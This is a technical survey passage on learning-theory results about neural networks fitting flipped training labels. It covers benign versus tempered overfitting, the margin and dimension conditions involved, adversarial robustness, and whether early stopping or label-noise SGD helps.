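All the results so far in which a network fits flipped labels and still classifies new points well require a signal of suitable strength, and almost all require far more dimensions than examples. When these conditions fail, the network may fit every label and classify new points badly, or it may never fit the flipped labels.

### Three outcomes for the same network

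George, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*, proved that a single set-up can lead to harmless fitting or to either of these outcomes, depending on the margin γ. Every input has length 1, and an example with clean label ỹ has the form

x = ỹ(γv + √(1 − γ²) z),

where v is the true direction and z is a random unit vector perpendicular to it. Every point therefore lies exactly γ from the true boundary. The signal's share of the squared length is γ², which corresponds to about ‖μ‖²/d for the clusters in the previous section.

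The network has plain ReLU units and fixed outer weights, and full-batch gradient descent minimises the hinge loss. Of the n labels, k are flipped, with the same number in each class. The choice of which labels to flip does not depend on z, so the theorems do not cover an adversary who chooses them after seeing the inputs.

The outcomes below ignore constant and logarithmic factors. The example uses n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and k = 10, and c is a small constant.

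| γ² | In the example | Flipped labels | Error on new clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/√(nd) | below 0.0001 | fitted | at least 1/8 |
| from 1/√d to 1/n | 0.001 to 0.01 | fitted | at most exp(−cdγ⁴) |
| from 1/n to 1/k | 0.01 to 0.1 | not fitted | at most exp(−cdγ⁴) |

The results in the first two rows also require d to be at least about n² log n. George and colleagues prove nothing for values between 0.0001 and 0.001, but Xu and Gu's theorem for the logistic loss covers most of that range.

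The limit of 1/n arises for the same reason as the previous section's upper limit on the signal for the plain average. A flipped example's squared length, here 1, must exceed the opposing signal from the correct labels, here about nγ².

When nγ² is larger, the correctly labeled examples push the weights until no hidden unit is active on the flipped point. The network then outputs zero there, the loss stays at 1 and the gradient from that example vanishes, so the network never fits it. This cannot happen with leaky units, which respond to every input.

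For the weakest signals, the theorem gives the same errors with any number of flipped labels, including none. The network fits each training example using the example's random part z and learns almost nothing about v, although sign(v·x) would classify every new point correctly. The proof bounds the error from below using the linear part of the network's output. Wherever that part has the wrong sign, the network misclassifies x or −x, so if the sign is wrong on a quarter of the inputs, the error is at least one eighth.

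### Two phases of training

The proof counts the updates that each hidden unit receives from correctly labeled examples and from flipped ones. It cannot use the loss-ratio bound from the previous section, because under the hinge loss some examples produce no update while others produce a full one.

In the first phase, no example has reached zero loss. The correctly labelled examples all push the network in the same direction, so their losses fall together until they are close to zero. In the second phase, these examples stay near y f(x) = 1 and contribute to only some of the steps. The flipped examples keep contributing until the network fits them or no unit responds to them any more.

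The network can fit a flipped example only if at least one suitable unit stays active on it throughout training. When γ² is below about 1/n, the occasional updates from correct examples spread over so many units that enough suitable ones stay active. Training stops after at most about n/η steps, whereas under the logistic loss the weights keep growing.

### Fewer dimensions

*Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension* (Karhadkar, George and colleagues, 2024) lowered the required dimension from about n² log n to a constant multiple of n. For 10,000 examples, the requirement drops from about a billion dimensions to some multiple of ten thousand. The data are nearly the same as before, with Gaussian noise perpendicular to v. The network has leaky ReLU units and is trained with the hinge loss.

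The new proof needs only that all singular values of the matrix formed by the noise vectors lie between two positive constants, whereas earlier proofs needed every pair of inputs to be nearly perpendicular. The singular-value condition holds once d exceeds a suitable multiple of n, and it implies that the shortest weight vector producing chosen outputs t₁, …, t_n on the noise vectors has a squared length of order Σ t_i².

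The proof also shows that gradient descent keeps the weights short. When d is at least n, the inputs are linearly independent, so any labelling, flips included, has a halfspace that fits it. Let w* be the maximum-margin linear classifier, the shortest vector with y_i(w*·x_i) ≥ 1 on every training example. A version of the Perceptron argument shows that gradient descent reaches zero loss with weights whose length, adjusted for width, is at most of order 1/α times that of w*. Karhadkar and colleagues call this *approximate margin maximisation*.

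If the network's weights are short enough, it can fit the correct labels only by using the signal. Take n = 10,000, k = 100 and γ² = 0.1, and ignore constants. Fitting every label through the noise alone would require weights with a squared length of about n, or 10,000. Fitting the correct labels through the signal and only the flipped ones through the noise requires about 1/γ² + k, or 110. At α = 0.5, the squared length of the network's weights can be at most four times that, or 440, which is far too little to fit the correct labels without the signal.

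The theorem requires k to be at most a small multiple of α²n, and γ² to be at least of order 1/k. The error on clean labels is then at most exp(−Cα²d/k) for some constant C, and a companion theorem gives a lower bound of exp(−C′d/(αk)). If a fixed share of the labels is wrong and d is a fixed multiple of n, neither bound changes as n grows. The error can therefore be small when d is a large enough constant multiple of n, but it approaches zero only if d grows faster than k, the number of flips.

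If γ² is below about α³/d, the network again fits every training label and has an error of at least 1/8, with or without flips. The result holds for any set of flipped examples chosen without regard to the true labels, but it does not cover an adversary who targets one class.

### Why a stronger signal does not simply help

When data points are nearly perpendicular to one another, training a leaky ReLU network with the logistic loss often produces a linear boundary, so results about linear classifiers are useful for understanding networks too. In *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik studied the maximum-margin linear classifier when labels are flipped at random. They found that beyond a certain signal strength, a stronger signal no longer lowers their error bound.

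A calculation with exactly perpendicular noise shows why. Return to the clusters at μ and −μ, with noise vectors of length √d. Let w be the maximum-margin classifier, and let a = w·μ be the part of its output that the signal supplies. On a correctly labelled example, the noise has to supply the remaining 1 − a to bring y_i(w·x_i) to 1. On a flipped example, the signal counts against the label, so the noise has to supply 1 + a. The squared length of w is then

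a²/‖μ‖² + (n/d) · [(1 − ν)(1 − a)² + ν(1 + a)²].

Without flips, a strong signal makes the first term negligible, a approaches 1 and w becomes very short. With flips, the best a approaches only 1 − 2ν, and the length of w cannot fall below 2√(ν(1 − ν)n/d). For n = 100, d = 1,000,000 and ν = 0.1, the formula gives:

| ‖μ‖² | Distance from cluster centre to true boundary | To learned boundary, no flips | To learned boundary, 10% flips | Angle between w and μ, 10% flips |
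|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 76° |
| 10,000 | 100 | 71 | 48 | 61° |
| 100,000 | 316 | 302 | 112 | 69° |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 995 | 131 | 82° |

With flipped labels, the distance to the learned boundary levels off at about 133 as the clusters move farther apart. This starts around ‖μ‖² = d/n, which is 10,000 here. Beyond that point, w turns away from μ because the boundary has to pass close enough to both clusters to put the flipped points on the wrong side.

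The points vary by about one unit in any direction, so a distance of 133 still gives practically no errors on new points. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that fitting the flips remains harmless when the signal strength ‖μ‖ is well above (d/n)^(1/4) and d is large enough, roughly n² or more depending on the tails of the noise. They also prove lower bounds that level off in the same way, so the levelling-off is not an artefact of the proof. The inputs may have quite different lengths, and their distribution needs only slightly more than two finite moments.

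*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) extends the result to boundaries that need not pass through the origin, again for random flips. Adding a constant term is the same as giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1. This shared coordinate makes the inputs less perpendicular, so the proof requires more total variance in the noise, at least of order n²/ν in the most favourable case. The earlier conditions already imply this if the noise is equally strong in every direction.

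Kondo writes that high noise makes the new requirement stricter, but the factor 1/ν makes it stricter as flips become rarer. It would be odd for real damage from flips to increase as they become rarer, and Kondo acknowledges that the extra factors may come from the proof.

### What one flipped point spoils in one dimension

In a low-dimensional space, new points fall close to training points, so the network's behaviour around a flipped point matters. Suppose 1,000 training points are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, all with true label +1, and 100 of them have their labels flipped at random. If straight lines join the labels, the line between a flipped point and a correct neighbour rises from −1 to +1 and crosses zero halfway. Each flipped point therefore causes errors on half of the gap on each side, a total length of 0.001. If two neighbours are both flipped, the whole gap between them is misclassified,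 which still makes 0.001 for each.

The hundred flips make the classifier wrong on 10% of the interval. With 100,000 points, each misclassified stretch is a hundred times shorter, but there are a hundred times as many of them, so the error on clean labels is still 10%.

In 2022 Mallinar and colleagues named this behaviour *tempered* overfitting. As the sample grows, the clean error approaches a value between zero, which is the benign case, and one half, which they call *catastrophic*. A classic example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point. Its clean error also approaches ν.

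Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that ReLU networks with constant terms behave the same way in one dimension, at any width that can fit the data. As in the example, the true label is always +1 and the flips are random. For every network that satisfies the KKT conditions from the previous section, the clean error on a large sample lies between cν⁵ and C√ν. The lower bound has a fifth power because the proof guarantees a spoilt gap only where five flipped points occur in a row.

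If the network is also a local minimum of the margin problem, the error is proportional to ν. The proof shows that the output of such a network follows a straight line from −1 to +1 between an isolated flipped point and the next correctly labeled point, as in the example.

In the straight-line example, an adversary who fixes the flip probabilities in advance would do no more harm than random flips, because the spoilt share of the interval still approaches ν. An adversary who first sees where randomly placed points fall could flip the labels of the most isolated tenth and spoil about 25% of the interval. The theorems for networks don't cover either adversary.

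### Smoothness does not help

A function can fit a flipped label while spoiling much less than half of each neighbouring gap. If it dipped below zero only within a hundredth of that distance, the flips in the example would spoil 0.1% of the interval instead of 10%. The specially initialised networks of Park and colleagues fit flipped labels with narrow spikes like these, which narrow quickly as the sample grows. Methods that favour smooth functions produce wider spikes, because a narrow spike needs steep slopes.

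In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) prove that fitting all the noisy labels can keep a function's expected loss above the best possible by a fixed amount, however large the sample. The result holds in any fixed dimension for functions whose *Sobolev norm* is within a constant factor of the smallest possible for such a fit. This norm measures the size of a function together with its derivatives up to some order, and the proof covers a certain range of orders.

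The argument extends the one-dimensional calculation to d dimensions. A constant share of the training points have flipped labels and lie at least about n^(−1/d) from their nearest neighbour. The bound on the norm keeps the function from changing back quickly away from these points, so it misclassifies a ball of volume of order 1/n around each one. There are on the order of n such balls, so their total volume does not shrink as n grows.

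The theorem concerns regression losses, which are zero only when the output equals the label. It does not show that trained networks have such small norms. It also requires every input to have some chance of a bad label, so it does not cover an adversary who flips every label in one region and none elsewhere.

How bad the damage looks can also depend on the loss used to measure it. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro showed in 2023 that for one-dimensional ReLU networks with the smallest possible weights, overfitting is tempered under absolute error but catastrophic under squared error, because squaring gives much more weight to the places where the function overshoots.

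### More examples than dimensions

Kornowski and colleagues also show that the damage disappears in high dimensions. Their inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and the true label is still always +1. If d is at least about n², up to logarithms, and the network's weights are not much longer than the shortest that fit the data with margin 1, the clean error goes to zero for small enough ν. This happens mainly because of the constant terms. A positive constant fits all the correct labels at once, so the network needs the inputs only to fit the flipped ones. Without constant terms, a network with two hidden units that fits even one flipped label is wrong on at least half the sphere.

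Between one dimension and n² dimensions, the evidence is experimental. The researchers trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on 500 or 2,000 examples in various dimensions, with flip rates from 5% to 50%, until the networks fitted every label. At low dimensions, the clean error grew in proportion to the flip rate. It fell gradually towards zero as d rose relative to n, except at flip rates near one half, where it stayed well above zero even in the highest dimensions they tried. Varying the width from 50 to 3,000 units made almost no difference, including at d = 250 with 500 examples. Earlier, Mallinar and colleagues found tempered overfitting in a three-layer network with ten input dimensions and up to 360,000 examples.

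No theorem explains these results when n exceeds d and d is more than one, except for specially initialised networks. The linear theory fails there because a halfspace generally cannot fit the flipped labels, so no maximum-margin linear classifier exists. The theorems of Hashimoto and colleagues and the 2024 theorem on leaky ReLU networks both require such a classifier. A wide network can still fit the labels by bending its decision boundary, but nobody has proved how much of the space around the flipped points it then misclassifies. The experiments used random flips, so they do not show what an adversary could do.

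### Small changes to the input

Even if fitting the flipped labels hardly affects the error on new points, it can make the classifier easier to fool. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved this for any classifier that fits randomly flipped labels, whatever its form. Suppose N balls of radius r cover the data, each contains points of only one class, and each holds a share of at least 1/N of the data. If

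n ≥ (N/ν) · log(N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every ball contains a flipped training point. The classifier is wrong at that point, so a change of at most 2r is enough to turn any input into a misclassified one.

If the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into 100 stretches of length 0.01, with a flip rate of 10% and δ = 0.01, about 9,200 examples are enough that, with 99% probability, every input lies within 0.01 of a misclassified one, however narrow the spikes are. An adversary who chose the flips after seeing the sample would need only 100 flips, one per stretch, or about 1% of the labels.

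The number of small balls needed to cover the data grows very quickly with the dimension, so the theorem implies little about the high-dimensional clusters. But the maximum-margin calculation shows a similar effect there. At ‖μ‖² = 1,000,000, fitting 10% flipped labels reduces the distance between the cluster centre and the learned boundary from 995 units to 131, while the error on unaltered inputs is practically zero in both cases.

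In experiments on image data, Sanyal and colleagues found that networks trained to fit noisy labels became easier to fool as the share of wrong labels rose. They add that real networks are far more vulnerable than memorised noise alone would explain, and that removing the wrong labels does not make them robust.

*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger version of the theorem, but its experiments suggest that the labelling mistakes people naturally make harm robustness less than uniformly random flips do. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that overfitting that is benign on ordinary inputs can make the error on slightly altered inputs grow without limit, even when the true function is robust.

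Training methods designed for robustness partly avoid the problem by not fitting every label. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in the standard training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and networks trained on deliberately altered inputs did not fit some of these images. The networks also failed to fit some unusual images with correct labels, which partly explains their lower accuracy on ordinary test images.

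## Is early stopping what protects a network from flipped labels?

Stopping training early is the simplest way to keep a network from fitting flipped labels, but it isn't always necessary. The usual argument for it is that networks learn the true pattern first and the mistakes later, so a network that trains for long enough loses its protection. However, results on benign overfitting show that a network can fit flipped labels and still classify new data correctly, and experiments from 2026 suggest that some deep networks gain almost nothing from stopping early.

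### Shared patterns before mistakes

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a network 100 times on real images, each time for a single pass from different random weights. The network classified some images correctly in almost every run and others in almost none. When they replaced the images with random noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. This suggests that the network was learning patterns shared by many images, which some images fit better than others, rather than memorising images one at a time.

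Li and colleagues showed how much early stopping can help. They gave random labels to part of the MNIST training set and trained a network with 4.8 million weights on 50,000 images. After 200 passes, the network had fitted nearly all the corrupted labels and did worse on test images. When they stopped training after a few passes, the network assigned almost every training image its true label, even with half the labels corrupted.

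Li and colleagues' theorem about tightly clustered inputs suggests why. The network's output has nearly the same gradient at every point in a cluster, so a small change in the weights moves the outputs for those points together. Under the squared loss, training moves this shared output toward the cluster's average label. If a quarter of the points in a +1 cluster have flipped labels, the average is +0.5, and the network predicts +1 for all of them. To fit the flips, the network must give very different outputs to almost identical inputs. Li and colleagues prove that the weights stay close to their starting values while the network learns the clusters, within a distance that does not depend on the network's width, and that fitting the flips requires the weights to move much farther.

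### Overfitting on a slower clock

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, calculated how far apart the two stages lie for a network of the form

f(x) = (1/m) Σ a_j σ(w_j·x).

Training changes both layers but keeps every w_j at length one. The labels are real numbers that depend on one hidden direction in the input, plus Gaussian noise, so nothing is flipped. The inputs are Gaussian, and the network minimises the squared loss by gradient flow. If the outer weights a_j start at a fixed size, training goes through three periods:

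| Training time | Outer weights a_j | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Of order 1 | of order 1 | training and test error fall together |
| Between 1 and m | growing, but far below √m | training error falls slowly, test error stays roughly flat |
| Of order m or longer | of order √m | training error goes to zero, test error rises |

The delay comes from the outer weights, which take a time of order m to grow to order √m. A bound that Peter Bartlett proved in 1996 implies that this network can fit pure noise only if its outer weights are that large. In the last period, the network also loses what it had learned as the inner weights turn away from the hidden direction, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning". If the outer weights start at order √m, the network skips some or all of the useful first period.

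In this theory, a network with 100 times as many hidden units starts to overfit about 100 times later if it also trains on 100 times as much data, which keeps the number of examples per weight fixed. This result doesn't show that widening a network delays overfitting on a given training set.

Most of the analysis uses dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics that tracks a few averages instead of every weight. It approximates the network's errors by Gaussian random functions, and its predictions agree well with simulations of real networks. Montanari and Urbani also prove rigorously that the gap between training and test error stays small up to times well below m^(1/4), where m is the number of hidden units. Ignoring constants, m^(1/4) is 10 for a network with 10,000 hidden units, whereas in the theory overfitting starts at a time of around 10,000.

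*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) finds a similar order for wrong labels in classification. A two-layer convolutional network first fits every correctly labelled example but not the mislabelled ones, then memorises the wrong labels and gets worse on new data. However, Kou and colleagues proved that fitting flipped labels can be harmless on similar data if the signal is strong enough. So we can't infer how much harm the flips do from the fact that a network fits them last.

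### Deep networks that do best at the end

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, tested whether image classifiers really need to stop early. Their training set had 7,000 images from CIFAR-10:

- 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels
- 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random

No rule can predict the automobile labels, so a network can fit them only by memorising. The researchers tracked how many automobiles each network had fitted and how well it classified 2,000 new cats and dogs. They compared convolutional networks with two, four and six layers, two deeper residual networks, and a network with frozen random filters and a trainable output layer. Each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trainable weights per image. They trained the networks with no frozen filters for 1,500 passes over the training data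 with the squared loss, using SGD with momentum and no weight decay or data augmentation. Each curve averages about 30 runs.

The test error of the frozen network and the smaller or shallower ones fell and then rose as they fitted the automobiles, which is what the usual account predicts. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting every random label, and their error hardly rose afterwards.

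The test set contains no automobiles, so a network could fit their random labels without making more test errors. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 cats and dogs instead. About half of those labels were correct by chance, so roughly 10% of the training labels were wrong. At the two larger sizes, the deeper networks again did best after fitting all the random labels, although some then got visibly worse. With a more standard training procedure (logistic loss, augmented images and a falling learning rate), all five architectures stayed close to their best test error.

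The pattern also held in runs with automobiles across training sets of 1,536 to 9,216 images, batch sizes of 128 to 1,024 and random-label shares of up to 80%. The final accuracy differed a lot between these runs. The random labels could therefore have done harm even where the curve was flat, but stopping earlier would not have avoided it. The runs also don't show what happens at full convergence, because the training loss was still above zero when they ended.

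Older results fit this picture only partly. The MNIST network of Li and colleagues had almost 100 weights per image and still got worse with long training, so a large number of weights is not enough to prevent the decline. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained several types of network on image collections with up to 200 classes, including ResNet-18 on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. With partly random labels, test accuracy typically peaked early and then fell substantially. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová state their hypothesis for image classification in general, but they tested networks only on cats and dogs, with fewer than 10,000 training images. The number of classes, the network design or the training procedure could explain the disagreement.

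### A case that can be solved exactly

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová studied *kernel methods* to find out whether the end of a training run can be its best point. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and the classifier adds up the similarities between a new input and the training examples, each multiplied by its own coefficient. Very wide networks whose weights barely move during training behave this way.

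The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, a halfspace determines the clean labels, and each label flips at random with probability ν. The number of examples n and the dimension d grow together at a fixed ratio. Training follows gradient flow on the squared loss, without a regularization penalty, until the model fits every label.

Suppose the kernel depends only on c, the cosine of the angle between two inputs, so that k = κ(c). Two numbers describe it:

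- the linear part, L = κ′(0)
- the higher-order part, H = κ(1) − κ(0) − κ′(0)

In high dimensions, two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so c is close to zero and their similarity varies almost linearly with c. This linear part lets the classifier carry the rule from one example to another. When an input is compared with itself, c = 1, and the higher-order part, H, adds to the similarity. H therefore lets the classifier fit each training example's label while hardly affecting its predictions elsewhere.

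Stopping early lowers the test error exactly when

H/L < π/(2(1 − 2ν)²) − 1.

Otherwise the test error falls all the way to the endpoint. The threshold rises with the flip rate:

| Flip rate ν | Early stopping helps if H/L is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 1.45 |
| 20% | 3.36 |
| 40% | 38 |

For the common kernel exp(−b(1 − c)), H/L is 0.72 at b = 1 and 2.19 at b = 2. With 10% of the labels flipped, training should stop early at b = 1 and run to the end at b = 2. With 20% flipped, it should stop early in both cases. The number of examples per dimension doesn't affect the threshold, but it changes how much early stopping helps.

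Once the kernel has fitted every label, it classifies new inputs as ridge regression would, which is a linear model fitted with a penalty on its squared weights. The ratio H/L acts as the penalty, and the right-hand side of the formula is the best penalty for that flip rate. If H/L is too small, early stopping supplies some of the missing regularisation. If H/L is too large, the classifier is already over-regularised, and stopping early would regularise it further. When the two sides are equal, the fully fitted kernel has a lower test error than any other kernel of this type at any stopping time. An explicit ridge penalty can bring a kernel with too small an H/L to the same error, but early stopping cannot.

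The gains from early stopping can be tiny. For a kernel with H/L of about 1.9, stopping early helps above a flip rate of 13%, and the researchers' map of the benefit shows gains of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. Even the best endpoint is not always a good classifier. With 1.5 examples per dimension, their formula gives a clean error of about 25% at a flip rate of 5%, compared with 21% without flips.

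The solvable model shows that early stopping can be useless even when many labels are wrong, but it does not explain what happens in the deep networks. Its kernel, or measure of similarity, stays fixed, whereas a deep network's changes during training. Nobody has shown that large, deep networks reach a similar balance between the two parts, or why small and shallow ones would not. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave both questions open.

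### When the noisy labels come first

The usual order of learning, with correct labels fitted before wrong ones, can also reverse. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on arithmetic such as a + b modulo 113, after replacing some of the answers with wrong ones. In the first passes through the data, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones. This happened with every optimiser they tried, including SGD, and with a three-layer network on MNIST.

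These runs used full-batch training, which averages over all examples at every step, and Liu and Lu suggest that a mislabelled example can then affect the weights more than a correct one. In modular arithmetic, networks may also find the rule only long after memorising the training set, so a short run can end before the network has found it. Larger networks did better on new sums even after fitting every wrong answer, but the standard runs used weight decay, so this result can't be attributed to plain training alone.

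The trained networks had learned more of the rule than their answers showed. Each hidden unit's weights formed a roughly periodic pattern, and Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit. With 80% of the training answers wrong, the filtered network was almost perfectly accurate on new sums. Most of what they removed had served to reproduce the wrong answers. Designing the filter requires knowing what solutions to modular addition look like, and a more general method that selected whole units recovered much less.

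Ketha and Ramaswamy found something similar in image classifiers. They built simple classifiers on the outputs of individual layers, using the same corrupted labels as the network. The accuracy of these classifiers usually rose and peaked together with the network's. After the peak, the accuracy of the best ones fell less than the network's and levelled off higher. For many networks, they could improve test accuracy without further training by replacing the weights of the last layer.

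So at least part of the apparent forgetting comes from how a network turns its internal features into an answer. This differs from the feature unlearning described by Montanari and Urbani, in which the inner weights lose the hidden direction. Early stopping also may not reach the best accuracy the network's features allow. In ResNet-18 with many random labels, a classifier built on an early layer of the untrained network beat the network's best early-stopped accuracy.

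### Knowing when to stop

Even where early stopping helps, someone has to decide when to stop. The 2021 theorem avoids this problem because its error bound holds for the network at a randomly chosen step of a single pass through the data. With repeated passes, practitioners usually choose the stopping point by monitoring the error on held-out examples.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested a stopping rule that needs no held-out labels. The rule scores a network's predictions, giving zero when they are completely uncertain or completely certain, and stops training when the average score peaks. They did 89 runs on MNIST, with the wrong labels spread evenly over the incorrect classes. At corruption rates of up to 40%, the peak came before memorisation began, and the rule did about as well as established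 ones. At 60% and above, the peak came during memorisation, and stopping there lost much more accuracy.

The rule also did worse than established rules when all the wrong labels within a class were the same, for example when every mislabelled 3 became a 4. The peak then came within the first two passes. This noise is more systematic, but the mislabelled images are still chosen at random within each class. In binary classification, it would be the same as spreading the wrong labels evenly, because each image has only one possible wrong label.

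In runs where every training label was wrong and drawn evenly from the other nine classes, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. This happened because the network had learned to avoid the correct class. Wrong labels can thus contain a pattern that a network can learn.

### Fresh flips as a training tool

*Label noise SGD* is easy to confuse with training on bad data because it flips labels on purpose. At every step, it draws new random flips for the examples it uses and applies them only for that step. The stored labels never change, so an example flipped at one step will usually have its original label at the next.

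With the logistic loss and no flipped labels, a network can always lower its loss by becoming more confident. If labels are flipped with probability p, the average loss on an example is lowest when y f(x) = log((1 − p)/p), or about 2.2 at p = 0.1. Confidence beyond that point raises the average loss, which limits how much the network can memorise individual examples.

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, prove that randomly flipping labels afresh at each training step can help a network generalise when the signal is weak. Their inputs have a signal patch and a noise patch, as in the work of Kou and colleagues, but all the original labels are correct. Under their conditions, a two-layer convolutional network trained by standard gradient descent reaches an arbitrarily small training loss but has a test error of at least 24%. With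 fresh flips, the training loss stays well above zero, but after a suitable number of steps the test error is at most 2exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C. The flips keep the memorised part of each filter bounded while the signal part continues to grow. The protection here comes from the path that training takes, which requires more steps.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, analysed a network that has no activation functions and predicts real numbers. Label noise makes the outer weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the inner ones. This takes the network out of lazy training, where weights hardly move, and its units then align with the true rule. On CIFAR-10, flipping labels with probability 5% to 20% raised ResNet-18's test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

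Neither result shows that flipping labels in a training set helps. A permanent flip pulls the network towards the same wrong answer on every pass, while flips redrawn at each step average out. Online SGD never repeats a flip, so if the flips are random, the training in the 2021 theorem amounts to label noise SGD on an unlimited supply of clean examples.

### Flips that form a pattern

All the explanations of early stopping above depend on the wrong labels having no simple pattern, but an adversary can flip labels in a pattern. If an adversary flips every label in a cluster, a case excluded by the assumptions of Li and colleagues' theorem, the cluster's average label is wrong, and the network learns that wrong label as early as it learns the labels of the other clusters. Early stopping also doesn't favour the true line in the earlier example, where a tilted line fits all the corrupted labels.

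Held-out examples do not help in choosing when to stop if the adversary has corrupted them in the same way. Under random flips, the errors on corrupted and clean labels are lowest at the same step, but under adversarial flips they can move in opposite directions. In the strip experiment of Frei and colleagues, choosing the step with the best held-out accuracy favoured networks that had learned the flipped strip. The leaky ReLU network did not learn the strip because it lacked constant terms, not because its run was short.

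Few experiments have tested deliberately chosen flips. In the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here, nobody selected the labels to corrupt by looking at individual inputs. The closest case is the class-to-class noise on which Baygorrea and Gomes's stopping rule did poorly. It is therefore unknown whether the large, deep networks studied by Boncoraglio and Zdeborová would still do best at the end of training if an adversary chose the flips.
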